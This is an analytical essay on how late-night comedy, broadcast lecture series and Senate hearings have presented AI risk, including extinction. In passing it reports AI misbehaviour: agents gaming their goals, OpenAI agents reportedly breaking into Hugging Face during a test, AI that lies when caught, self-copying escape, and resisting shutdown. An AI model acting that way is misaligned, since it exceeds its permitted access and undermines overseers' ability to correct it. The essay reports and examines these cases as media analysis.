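Television comedians began covering ChatGPT within months of its release. John Oliver made AI the main subject of his HBO show *Last Week Tonight* on 26 February 2023, a month before the pause letter. The animated series *South Park* covered it ten days later, and Jon Stewart did so on *The Daily Show* in April 2024. None of the three told viewers to worry about extinction. By the autumn of 2026, late-night hosts were regularly joking about extinction, and their jokes mostly mocked President Trump and the owners of AI companies.

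| Date | Host or programme | What viewers should fear | Main target of the jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Oliver | Biased software that nobody can explain | The technology |
| March 2023 | *South Park* | Fake affection and fake schoolwork | People who use ChatGPT |
| April 2024 | Stewart | Unemployment | Executives |
| April 2026 | Oliver | Chatbots that harm vulnerable people | AI companies |
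| September 2026 | Jimmy Kimmel | Extinction and disobedient AI | Trump |
| September to November 2026 | Stewart | Extinction, with nobody responsible in charge | Trump and company owners |
| September to November 2026 | *South Park* | Power cuts and corrupt deals | Billionaires and Trump |

Comedians can openly mock a speaker's motives, which news presenters usually have to leave to a guest. They can also state the obvious. After playing a clip of Senator Ted Cruz preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones, Stewart offered a third option, "No killer robots". Jokes can also keep people watching a long explanation. Oliver spent half an hour on chatbots in April 2026, more than four times as long as PBS gave to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

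### Oliver's stupid machines

In 2023 Oliver spent a couple of sentences on "The AI Apocalypse" before turning to what he called more immediate dangers, according to the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft. He had just quoted Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a reporter that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. He told viewers that such a program is "just generating text" and isn't self-aware, at least not yet. That is a fair response to worries that the chatbot was suffering, but the extinction argument doesn't require a self-aware machine. A chess program can beat a human player even though, as far as anyone knows, it has no inner life.

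He also said that all AI then in use was "narrow", meaning it could do only one task or a few related ones. The label already fit ChatGPT poorly, because he had just shown it writing news copy, a school essay and an Eminem-style rap about cats.

Most of the segment was about how such software goes wrong. Oliver compared the software to a factory for Slim Jims, a dried-meat snack, because people know what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. In one of his examples, researchers trained a program on 130,000 pictures of skin to recognise cancer. It became more likely to classify a picture as cancerous if there was a ruler in it, because doctors often photograph tumours next to a ruler to show their size. In another, a company's hiring program rated being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the best signs of a good employee.

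Oliver used these cases to illustrate algorithmic harm, but they also support a step in the argument he had set aside. The cancer program learned something its makers never intended, much like the agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests. Oliver also showed a program whose only goal was to win *Breakout*, a game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. After 500 games it had found, without anyone suggesting it, that it could dig a tunnel at the side and bounce the ball along the top. This was harmless, but people worry that more capable systems may also pursue a goal in ways their makers did not foresee.

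He concluded that the problem with AI was that it was "stupid, in ways we can't always predict", not that it was smart. A system can be both smart and stupid, as in 2026, when OpenAI's agents were clever enough to break into Hugging Face but did it for the sake of a test.

Oliver wanted companies to make their systems explainable, under legal pressure if necessary, and he praised the European Union's plan for stricter rules on riskier uses. He didn't ask viewers to act on either issue. In June 2014, by contrast, he had asked them to send American regulators comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally, and the regulators' comment system broke down under the traffic.

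### Cheating, toast and jobs

In *South Park*'s "Deep Learning", broadcast on 8 March 2023, a schoolboy named Stan uses ChatGPT to write his essays and his romantic texts to his girlfriend. The danger in the episode is that people will stop making an effort for one another, which today's software is already good enough to cause. Trey Parker, who wrote the episode, gave ChatGPT a co-writing credit and used its text in the ending, where Stan blames the giant technology companies for packaging and selling the program as fast as they could. The comedians of 2026 made the same complaint seriously, but Stan is also using it to excuse his cheating.

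Stewart's segment of 1 April 2024 was about the promises of AI executives. TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’* describes how he built it, largely from clips:

1. Executives promise that AI will help to cure diseases and deal with climate change. One calls it more profound than fire or electricity.
2. Mark Zuckerberg shows off an AI app that helps people make toast.
3. Other executives let slip that they want to employ fewer people, and one refers to staff as a "tax".
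4. Six presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Joe Biden, promise that workers who lose their jobs to technology can retrain.

The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story* described the executives' own words as so absurd that Stewart barely needed to add a joke. But Stewart chose the clips, and he could have compared the executives' promises with AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins, which Oliver had praised a year earlier. The joke about toast was funnier. The presidents' speeches show that politicians keep making the same promise, but not how many people retrained or whether new jobs replaced the old ones.

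Stewart told his guest that evening, Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission, that Apple had asked him not to interview her on his previous show. He also said Apple had refused to let him discuss AI (Morris, 2024, *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*). A comedian's freedom to mock a company therefore depends partly on who pays for the programme. Parker and his co-creator Matt Stone have more of it than most. They have ridiculed Paramount, which owns their channel, although they signed a deal with it in 2025 worth about $1.5 billion, according to the Russian report *GTA VI против искусственного интеллекта* (Life.ru).

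### From the chatbot to the company

In April 2026, Stewart called AI a third "existential threat" after Iran and climate change. The Daily Beast's *Jon Stewart Predicts Real 'Existential Threat' of Trump Era* shows that he meant data centres that use up water and electricity, and workers who own no share of what they produce. Like Tristan Harris in *The Social Dilemma*, he used "existential" to describe a threat that would not necessarily kill anyone.

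Oliver returned to AI that same month with a long segment about chatbots and people who had killed themselves after confiding in them. He blamed the companies for rushing their products to market. Futurism's *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed* quotes his best argument, that a company which keeps insisting it is making its chatbot safer is tacitly admitting that the product was not ready for release. The argument is a little unfair by itself, since car makers also keep improving their brakes. But Oliver also played a clip of Noam Shazeer, then head of the chatbot company Character.AI, saying that the technology was ready for an explosion right now, "not like in five years when we solve all the problems".

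This time Oliver told parents to ask their children which chatbots they used, and warned people prone to mental illness to be extremely careful. Crooks and Liars' *John Oliver Goes All In On Attacking AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes his reminder that the corporation behind the machine is "trying to extract a monthly fee from you".

### Jokes about the end of the world

Coxon's resignation and Trump's response to it gave the hosts new material in September. Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 14 September Jimmy Fallon replied that he didn't think Trump could beat Wordle, a daily word puzzle. The jokes in OK! Magazine's *Jimmy Fallon Roasts Donald Trump’s 'High IQ' AI Guardrails Claim* (2026) are all about Trump, so viewers would have learned that someone was worried about AI but not why.

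OK! Magazine's *Jimmy Kimmel Has an Idea* (2026) quotes Kimmel telling his audience on 17 September that an Anthropic researcher saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI ending all human life. The quotation omits the researcher's ten-year deadline. Kimmel then said that Trump's assurance that robots would not take over was exactly what the president says at the start of a film in which they do.

He then described AI as a teenager who ignores instructions, does dangerous things and lies when caught, according to TheWrap. The comparison summarizes the incidents OpenAI had disclosed well, although it makes them sound like something the software will grow out of. His closing joke was that the Amish, who avoid much modern technology, had no idea what was happening and would be the only ones left. Under the extinction argument, the Amish would die too, because staying offline would protect nobody.

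Josh Johnson, one of Stewart's fellow hosts on *The Daily Show*, complained that nobody says how AI would kill everyone. Chris Anderson had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky a similar question at TED in 2023. Kimmel and Fallon did not need to address it, because their jokes worked as long as the audience had heard of the warning.

### Stewart's killer robots and his tower

Stewart returned to the subject repeatedly that autumn. On 21 September he played a news report that Trump had invested in companies tied to the AI boom. According to TheWrap, Stewart concluded that "we're all going to die" because a man who was already a billionaire wanted one last sweep round the supermarket.

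On 5 October Stewart discussed the White House accord under which AI companies would police themselves. He asked whether the companies had given Trump millions of dollars, pretended to listen to an earpiece, and announced that they had. The Daily Beast's *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* adds that Elon Musk had given $290 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. It also reports that the White House denied any conflict of interest, saying that neither Trump nor his family can influence how his portfolio is invested. The donations are a reason to distrust Trump's judgment about regulation, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. David Sacks had argued the same way for the other side when he accused Anthropic of raising the alarm for profit.

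Stewart's line "No killer robots" came from this episode. It matches the outcome in Liv Boeree's trap in which both competitors take their time, and the audience could see that this was the best outcome without knowing game theory. But Cruz feared that China would build the robots anyway, and Stewart's joke included no way to prevent that.

Coxon was Stewart's guest. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), a gossip site's account, reports that Stewart said he was "dumbstruck". Coxon told him that people inside Anthropic ask whether the model they train a year from now will be able to take over the world, and that their answer for now is probably not. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though the race pushed companies to skip oversight. The interview gave viewers a more careful account of the danger than the monologues had.

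At the end of November, Stewart took on the claim that America cannot slow down on AI because China would win. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after removing him, according to BroadwayWorld's *Jon Stewart on Jensen Huang's Return and the AI Race With China*. Commentators defended the decision by saying the race depended on him. Stewart illustrated their reasoning with a stack of props, which Drudge Retort describes as a globe on top of toy executives, the executives on an Nvidia box, and the box on a tiny Lego Huang. He then added Taiwan, where factories make Nvidia's newest chips within easy reach of China, and knocked the stack over.

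The tower showed that the plan for winning was precarious, but not that losing would be harmless. It also suggested, though Stewart didn't pursue the point, that governments have an unusually convenient place to control the race if every leading AI company depends on one supplier and one island. Yudkowsky's proposal to track the sale of all AI chips relies on that dependence.

*South Park* satirised the billionaires behind data centres and did not address extinction. TheWrap's *‘South Park’ Revives AI Deepfake Trump* describes an episode on 30 September in which billionaires in the form of disembodied penises fill a boy's back garden with data centres, cut off his electricity and buy the local news. In the season finale on 25 November, the town suspects Chinese hackers of causing its power cuts. The children expose the mayor's secret deal with the billionaires, but she keeps it and says the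 town has to compete with China. The title of SlashFilm's *South Park's Season 29 Finale Features The Scariest TV Scene Of 2026* (2026) refers to a scene with a zombie, not an AI.

### Whether satire teaches or persuades

Studies of other subjects have found that satire can inform viewers and draw attention to an issue. *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (Hardy, Gottfried and colleagues, 2014) surveyed about 1,200 American adults after Colbert had set up a real political fundraising group as a running joke. People who watched his show knew more about the rules on such groups, even compared with people who followed other news. The survey could not fully rule out that better-informed people chose to watch. *Agenda-Setting with Satire* (Boukes, 2019) found that a Dutch comedy programme's item on a proposed trade treaty increased public, press and political attention to the treaty.

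Satire can also make viewers more cynical. In Baumgartner and Morris's experiment (*The Daily Show Effect*, 2006), young people who saw Jon Stewart's jokes about the 2004 election rated both candidates lower and trusted the electoral system and the news media less. They also felt more confident that they understood politics.

The closest parallel to AI is a segment in which Oliver staged a "statistically representative" debate on climate change, with 97 scientists on one side and three on the other. Brewer and McKnight (2017) found in an experiment that the segment made viewers more likely to believe in global warming and to think that scientists do. Oliver could stage AI Impacts' latest survey in the same way, but the audience would see a divided profession, with about 51 of every 100 researchers putting the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

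None of these four studies was about AI, and jokes about Trump may work differently from jokes about trade. Ethan Thompson, a professor of media arts, told OK! Magazine that satire like *South Park*'s portrayal of Trump "is not about changing minds", because people who dislike Trump enjoy it and his supporters dismiss it (*‘South Park’ Season 29 Premiere Renames Town and Mocks Donald Trump*, 2026). If he is right, the hosts made extinction risk more familiar in 2026 but also easier to mistake for a partisan issue. In a monologue made up largely of jokes about Trump, Kimmel complained that people were backing whatever Trump said about AI.

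### Smaller broadcasts, longer clips

In 2025 the three network talk shows at 11.35 p.m. had average audiences totalling about 5.9 million, according to TV Insider's *Kimmel, Colbert, Gutfeld & More Late-Night Ratings Revealed*. Colbert's was the largest, and CBS ended his show in May 2026. The remaining two together averaged about 4.4 million that October, according to CinemaBlend's *Jimmy Kimmel’s Ratings Keep Going Up, Up, Up This TV Season* (2026). The total had fallen by about a quarter, even though Kimmel's audience had grown by half to 3 million. *The Daily Show*, on cable, averaged 931,000 in 2025. Cobb and Chitwood (2025), in *The Future of Late Night*, quote Stewart comparing his trade to "a Blockbuster kiosk inside a Tower Records", both American chains that had gone bankrupt.

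Many people now see only the clips. Stewart's 2024 segment on AI passed a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip*, though views can include repeat viewings. TheWrap's *'The Tonight Show' Sees 34% Increase in 18-to-49 Demo* reports that Fallon's show had more than 8 billion social media views in a year. A short clip can easily include the joke but omit the explanation around it. Johnson instead releases an hour of new material on his own YouTube channel every week and gets millions of views each time, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Daily Show’ Star Torches Missing Mitch*.

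## Broadcast lecture series

A broadcast lecture series gives one speaker several hours, and an invited audience asks questions after each lecture. The public broadcaster that chooses the speaker also lends them some of its authority. The BBC began its annual Reith Lectures in 1948 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. For 2021 it chose Stuart Russell (no relation), the first computer scientist to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). In UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), Russell says AI is everywhere in the media, "yet the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few".

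### What Russell did with the time

Russell's series, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, ran on Radio 4 in December 2021. The running times in Podurama's *The Reith Lectures podcast* add up to 3 hours 52 minutes. Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, timed the second programme and found that Russell spoke for 74 per cent of it. If he spoke for the same share of the others, he spoke for about 2 hours 51 minutes in total, more than nine times the limit for a TED talk.

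| Broadcast | Subject | Connection to the extinction argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | General-purpose AI and badly chosen objectives | Why AI may surpass people and have the wrong goals |
| 8 December | Autonomous weapons | None directly, because the weapons obey their owners |
| 15 December | Work | None directly |
| 22 December | Machines that are unsure what people want | How people might keep the ability to correct AI |

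Like many of the documentary directors, Russell spent much of the extra time on other dangers. That still left about 85 minutes for the extinction argument and his remedy, which is nearly the length of five TED talks.

### The walk that split the atom

Russell first had to persuade listeners to care about general-purpose AI, which he defined as AI that can quickly learn to do well at the full range of human tasks. He said it was a long way off, but warned against complacency with a story retold in *The Herald*. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read this in *The Times* and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said the problem had gone from impossible to "essentially solved in less than 24 hours".

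Szilard had the principle but did not know which material would work. Chemists in Berlin did not discover uranium fission until December 1938, and the first self-sustaining reaction followed in December 1942, nine years after the walk. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that a breakthrough could surprise everyone overnight.

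Russell then argued that the whole field had adopted a dangerous definition of success. Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) quotes the definition of human intelligence he started from, that people are intelligent to the extent that "our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". His argument continued roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines.
2. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them.
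3. People often leave out something they care about.
4. A more capable machine pursues the incomplete objective more effectively, which makes the omission more harmful.

With a superintelligence, he said, a wrong objective creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose".

His main example was social media. According to New Statesman (2021), he said designers had expected their software to show people more of what they already liked, but it learned to change people instead, because users with extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. If a moderate user clicks on 20 of every 100 items, even after the software has learned their tastes, and an extreme user clicks on 40, the software can double its clicks by gradually making the moderate user extreme.

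This example explains more than the coffee-fetching robot in his TED talk, because the product exists and the harm comes from treating the user as something to be altered. But the argument applies only if the software optimizes for clicks over the long term, since a program that only predicts the next click isn't rewarded for changing users over months.

Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a writer who attended the first lecture, set Russell's argument against an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and equally absurd that the AI could rewire brains but misunderstand a simple instruction. Social media is a partial counterexample to the first point, since companies gave their software influence over billions of people before anyone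 knew its effects. Alex Turner's point that an AI may know what people want and still not do it counts against the second.

*Prospect* also asked whether a machine that cannot adjust to what others want deserves to be called superintelligent. Reserving the word for considerate machines would not make an inconsiderate one any less dangerous.

### A million small drones

In the second lecture, recorded in Manchester, Russell called for a ban on weapons that find, select and attack people without human supervision. Such weapons do not need general-purpose AI. In 2017 he had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones. Russian commentators said the technology was 30 years away, and a Turkish company announced such a weapon three weeks later, according to a socialist magazine's summary, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*.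 Turkey's ambassador later denied that the drone had ever been autonomous, but Russell had kept a copy of the original adverts, which promised autonomous hits on human targets.

Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, replied on the day of the broadcast in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* (2021). He doubted that small autonomous weapons belonged in the same class as weapons of mass destruction, because people can use any weapon to kill illegally. Russell's answer is that a million rifles need a million people to fire them, whereas a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could afford.

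In June 2023 he suggested to a House of Lords committee that each weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6 (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A million would then cost £6 million. But a drone also needs motors, a camera and a processor. At £300 each, a million drones would cost £300 million, which many governments could afford but few terrorist groups could.

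Leveringhaus also asked how autonomous weapons differ from the automated ones that are already legal. This question is harder for Russell, because a ban needs a definition. He told the committee that the British government defined "autonomous" so strictly that it had renounced only "weapons that may never exist". He preferred the United Nations' definition, which is close to the one in his lecture.

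Ten people besides Russell and the chair, Anita Anand, spoke in the Manchester programme. By Scott's timings they spoke for 7 minutes 11 seconds in total, and three who worked in defence took about two thirds of that. The longest contribution, from the head of the AI laboratory at the defence ministry's research agency, lasted 1 minute 42 seconds. Scott complains that the programme looked like a debate but was heavily weighted towards Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years.

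Scott's complaint about airtime is weak, because listeners expect a lecturer to do most of the talking. The complaint about the title is more convincing. The lecture was billed as being about the future role of AI in warfare, but Scott argues that Russell said nothing about using AI to plan battles and left listeners with the impression that autonomous weapons were the only issue. In Scott's view, armies were more likely to use AI for supplies and maintenance.

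The peers pressed Russell on whether a ban could work. He conceded that nobody could stop the software from spreading, but said a treaty could prevent factories from mass-producing the weapons. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, asked how inspectors would recognise an autonomous drone if it differed from a human-piloted one only in its code. Russell proposed building human-piloted drones with a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software update could not make them autonomous. Somebody could still rewire a few drones by hand, but rewiring a million quickly or in secret would be much harder.

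### Paintbrushes and jobs

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment", and many of his colleagues dismissed it because earlier machines had created as many jobs as they destroyed. Russell defended Keynes in the third lecture with an analogy about paintbrushes, which also appears in his book *Human Compatible*. Invented numbers for a town of 2,000 houses show how it works:

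| Tool | Hours to paint a house | Houses painted | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush one hair wide | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow brush | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Wide brush | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Spray gun | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Better tools create work at first, because more people want their houses painted when painting is cheaper. Once every house has fresh paint, a faster tool only reduces the work. Both sides of the old argument can therefore be right, at different points in the table.

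Economists reply that customers who save money on painting will spend it on something else and create jobs there. Russell accepted this "wealth effect" but expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment", which would leave the painters without other jobs to move into. *Prospect* called it historically illiterate to expect either mass unemployment or total leisure, since past inventions changed society in ways nobody had planned. But unlike those inventions, general-purpose AI, by Russell's definition, could do nearly every kind of work.

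Russell expected inequality to grow and said he knew of no near-term solution except redistribution. Growing inequality is a serious problem, but people without jobs could still vote for a different policy, which they could not do after losing control to a machine.

### Asking before acting

In the last lecture, Russell returned to the three principles from his TED talk, under which a machine serves human preferences but is never certain what they are. The European Union had asked him whether it could turn Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into real law, and he had called them illogical and unworkable. *Prospect* noted that most of Asimov's stories show how such laws go wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about Russell's principles too.

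He now explained more fully where a machine would get its evidence. It should rely on human behaviour in general and on written records, as well as on what particular people tell it, because those people may be mistaken or malicious. The extra evidence would make it harder for one bad owner to mislead a machine, but the machine would still have to interpret it. The written record is full of wars, for example, and a machine would have to work out that most of the people in them would have preferred peace.

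Russell had also become less confident in the market. At TED he had said that companies would get human values right because one disastrous product could ruin an industry. In the Reith Lectures he added that companies gain from being first, so they need codes of conduct. The later argument is better because the incentive to be careful competes with an incentive to hurry.

APC, an international network that works on internet policy, found the ending of Russell's lectures too optimistic. Russell wanted machines to reflect the needs of many different people, but few governments or companies do. He also expected countries to cooperate because they would all benefit, but APC pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China and to the many poorer countries with little say in AI development.

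### Wooldridge's demonstrations

The Royal Institution, a scientific society in London, has held Christmas Lectures for young people since 1825. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave the 2023 series, *The Truth about AI*, in three televised parts of just under an hour each. He hoped viewers would learn to navigate AI, which he called the "most hyped" area of science, according to the University of Oxford.

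Wooldridge began with how a machine learns, whereas Russell had begun with what AI might do to humanity. In the first lecture, according to AIhub's *The Truth about AI* (2024), Wooldridge used hands-on demonstrations with audience members to explain ideas such as how a simple neural network sorts things into classes.

Contributors to the second lecture, on AI in everyday life, included Demis Hassabis, a dog called Freya, and a Sony researcher who worked on AI for a racing game, according to the Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3*. The third was about whether the future of AI was a dream or a nightmare. The Open University's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* describes one question on whether AI in charge of weapons could accidentally start wars and threaten our survival, and another on how the audience felt about kicking a robot dog.

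In that version of the danger, people hand weapons to an unreliable system. This doesn't require a superintelligence with its own goals, a prospect Wooldridge had long doubted. In his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*, he discussed runaway machine intelligence in a chapter on how we imagine things might go wrong, and unemployment, bias and autonomous weapons in the next chapter, on how things might actually go wrong.

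Demonstrations address some fears well. A child who has watched a network adjust its connections is less likely to believe a chatbot that says it wants to be free. But the same demonstration shows that engineers do not write the finished system's behaviour by hand, which is one reason Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky give for worrying. Understanding how AI learns does not by itself settle whether a much more capable system would be safe.

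### Bregman and the Hinton Lectures

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman gave the 2025 Reith Lectures, titled *Moral Revolution*. Anghami's podcast page *The Biggest Event in Human History* lists the last lecture as "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine". Bregman argued that small, committed groups can change what a society tolerates, as the campaigners against slavery did. He placed AI in a series about citizens and elites, whereas Russell's remedy depended mostly on engineers.

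On 25 February 2026, Canada's public broadcaster also devoted an hour of its radio programme *Ideas* to the 2025 Hinton Lectures (CBC, 2026). The AI Safety Foundation organised the lectures, in which Owain Evans, founder of the research group Truthful AI, discussed the risks of AI. The programme notes list the "grave risks" of AI as one of two things "most people agree on", which overlooks the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun about how grave they are.

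### An hour compared with eighteen minutes

The Christmas Lectures get 3 million views a year on BBC Four and the BBC's streaming service, according to the Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. That figure is for the lectures in general, not for Wooldridge's series. Russell's TED talk had about 1.47 million views after nearly three years. If everyone watched to the end, a typical year of Christmas Lectures would amount to nearly 3 million hours of viewing, compared with at most 440,000 for the TED talk. The difference is probably smaller, because people have more chances to stop watching during an hour-long lecture.

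A series can also lose people between episodes. The *New Statesman* called Russell's lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", but its review, like the radio columns in *The Herald* and *Church Times*, covered only the first. Their readers learned about the danger but not the remedy, which Russell broadcast three weeks later, three days before Christmas. His TED talk covered both within eighteen minutes.

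## Televised hearings

Witnesses at United States congressional hearings, unlike lecturers who choose their subject, have to respond to whatever the members ask, on camera and, before some committees, under oath. Committees stream most of their hearings, and the cable channel C-SPAN shows many of them in full. Most viewers see only an extract, in a news programme or on social media, and members plan their questions knowing this.

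### Seven minutes for each senator

The committee's chair invites most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses at least one. Each witness makes a short opening statement, and the members then take turns asking questions. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, held the best-known hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), 13 senators had seven minutes each to question three witnesses. If a senator talked for three of those minutes, each witness had an average of 80 seconds to answer. A witness can explain one step of the extinction argument in that time, as Geoffrey Hinton had done on PBS that month, but only if a senator asks about it.

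Most of the senators asked about matters more immediate than extinction. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks if a program imitated his songs. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in her state and received a false address. When the witness Gary Marcus warned about machine-written news, she thanked him for making the argument for her bill.

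Members also want lines that their staff can publish. After a second hearing in July 2023, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, opened with a quote from him: "AI is here and beware of what it will do". *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), released in May by the office of Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, quotes a question from his opening statement before turning to the witnesses.

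### The senator's cloned voice

Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a recording in which he seemed to regret that technology had outpaced regulation. He then revealed that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words. He asked listeners to imagine the same voice endorsing Vladimir Putin or a Ukrainian surrender.

This was a very good demonstration of impersonation, which viewers could judge for themselves. It showed nothing about machines escaping human control, since the software did exactly what Blumenthal's staff wanted. He also read out ChatGPT's explanation of why it had picked those themes and called the apparent reasoning "pretty impressive", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of how it reached its answer.

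Ten weeks later the senator told the subcommittee that the recording had "mesmerized and deeply frightened" people. He said he kept hearing the word "scary" in Connecticut. In his account, the voice trick had become part of a much larger fear, and the image that held people's attention was an out-of-control AI copying itself and perhaps creating viruses.

### Altman's worst fear

Senator Blumenthal quoted a sentence in which OpenAI's Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal misread the sentence, telling Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

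Altman's sentence was about human extinction, not jobs. It comes from a February 2015 blog post in which he explained that a machine need not be evil to wipe people out, because most goals could make use of the resources people need. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. Altman could have repeated it in 20 seconds, but he accepted the senator's interpretation and talked about employment. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better.

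Marcus ended his own answer on jobs by saying he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," he added. When Blumenthal let him reply, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

Altman's line made an excellent sound bite because it was grave, short and vague. It could apply equally to lost jobs, rigged elections or human extinction. Two weeks later he signed the 22-word extinction statement, so he was willing to use the word in writing. In July, Yoshua Bengio gave the same subcommittee a stronger version of the line, recalling Altman's warning that it "could go terribly wrong".

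John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only senator to talk about everyone dying. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, painfully, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman gave his most specific answer of the morning, proposing that models be tested before release for the ability to copy themselves and escape "into the wild". Nobody asked what such a model might do next. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

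### Openness or self-interest

Altman gave Kennedy three proposals:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. The agency would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release.
3. Independent experts would audit the results.

Senators were delighted to hear the industry ask for regulation. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall a large company pleading for regulation before, and summarised the message as "stop me before I innovate again". Cory Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn", and Blumenthal found the industry's willingness to take part "genuine and authentic". When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman drew a laugh by saying he loved his current job, then offered to recommend other people for the post.

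Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the day after the hearing, presented the testimony as a case for stricter rules. Much in the testimony supported this view. OpenAI proposed an agency that could shut it down, which a company that wanted no oversight would be unlikely to do. Altman also asked senators to spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

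The other reading is that OpenAI was helping to write rules that it could afford to follow and its rivals could not. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in tests and lawyers. That would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. Altman's exemption would protect the smaller company only until it became good enough to compete. Marcus named this danger, regulatory capture, at the hearing. Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the industries they are supposed to watch, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would run "circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

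IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, was less popular. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as hiring, through existing agencies. Lindsey Graham asked her for yes-or-no answers and kept interrupting her explanations. "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting," he said. Altman's plain "yes" to the same questions suited the format better. A serious argument for Montgomery's position was that existing regulators could act at once, though Chris Coons pointed out that they were short of money and powers. It also suited IBM, which mostly sold AI tools to other businesses.

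Later events support the sceptical reading more than the generous one. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. In June, *TIME* published documents showing that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the law's high-risk category.

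Marcus changed his mind about Altman too. At the hearing he had told viewers that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting beside him in a way that "just doesn't communicate on the television screen". In a 2024 article for *The Guardian*, he wrote that he, the Senate and the public had probably been played. Altman had told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus objected that Altman had left out an indirect stake through the investment firm Y Combinator. This suggests that senators gave too much weight to a witness's manner, but it doesn't make a licensing agency a bad idea, and Marcus had asked for something similar.

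Hawley also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Altman opposed a fixed-length pause, but said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, which was roughly what the letter asked for. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and Booker said that nobody was pausing.

### July 2023: the fuller argument, to fewer senators

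The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Axios (2023) described Amodei that morning as the head of a company known for being slow and careful. All three witnesses took extinction risk seriously, and the panel had no sceptic such as Yann LeCun. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five senators present, compared with 13 in May.

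This time Blumenthal raised extinction himself. He described an AI "programmed to resist any turning off". This gets the argument slightly wrong, because its proponents fear an AI that would resist without being programmed to.

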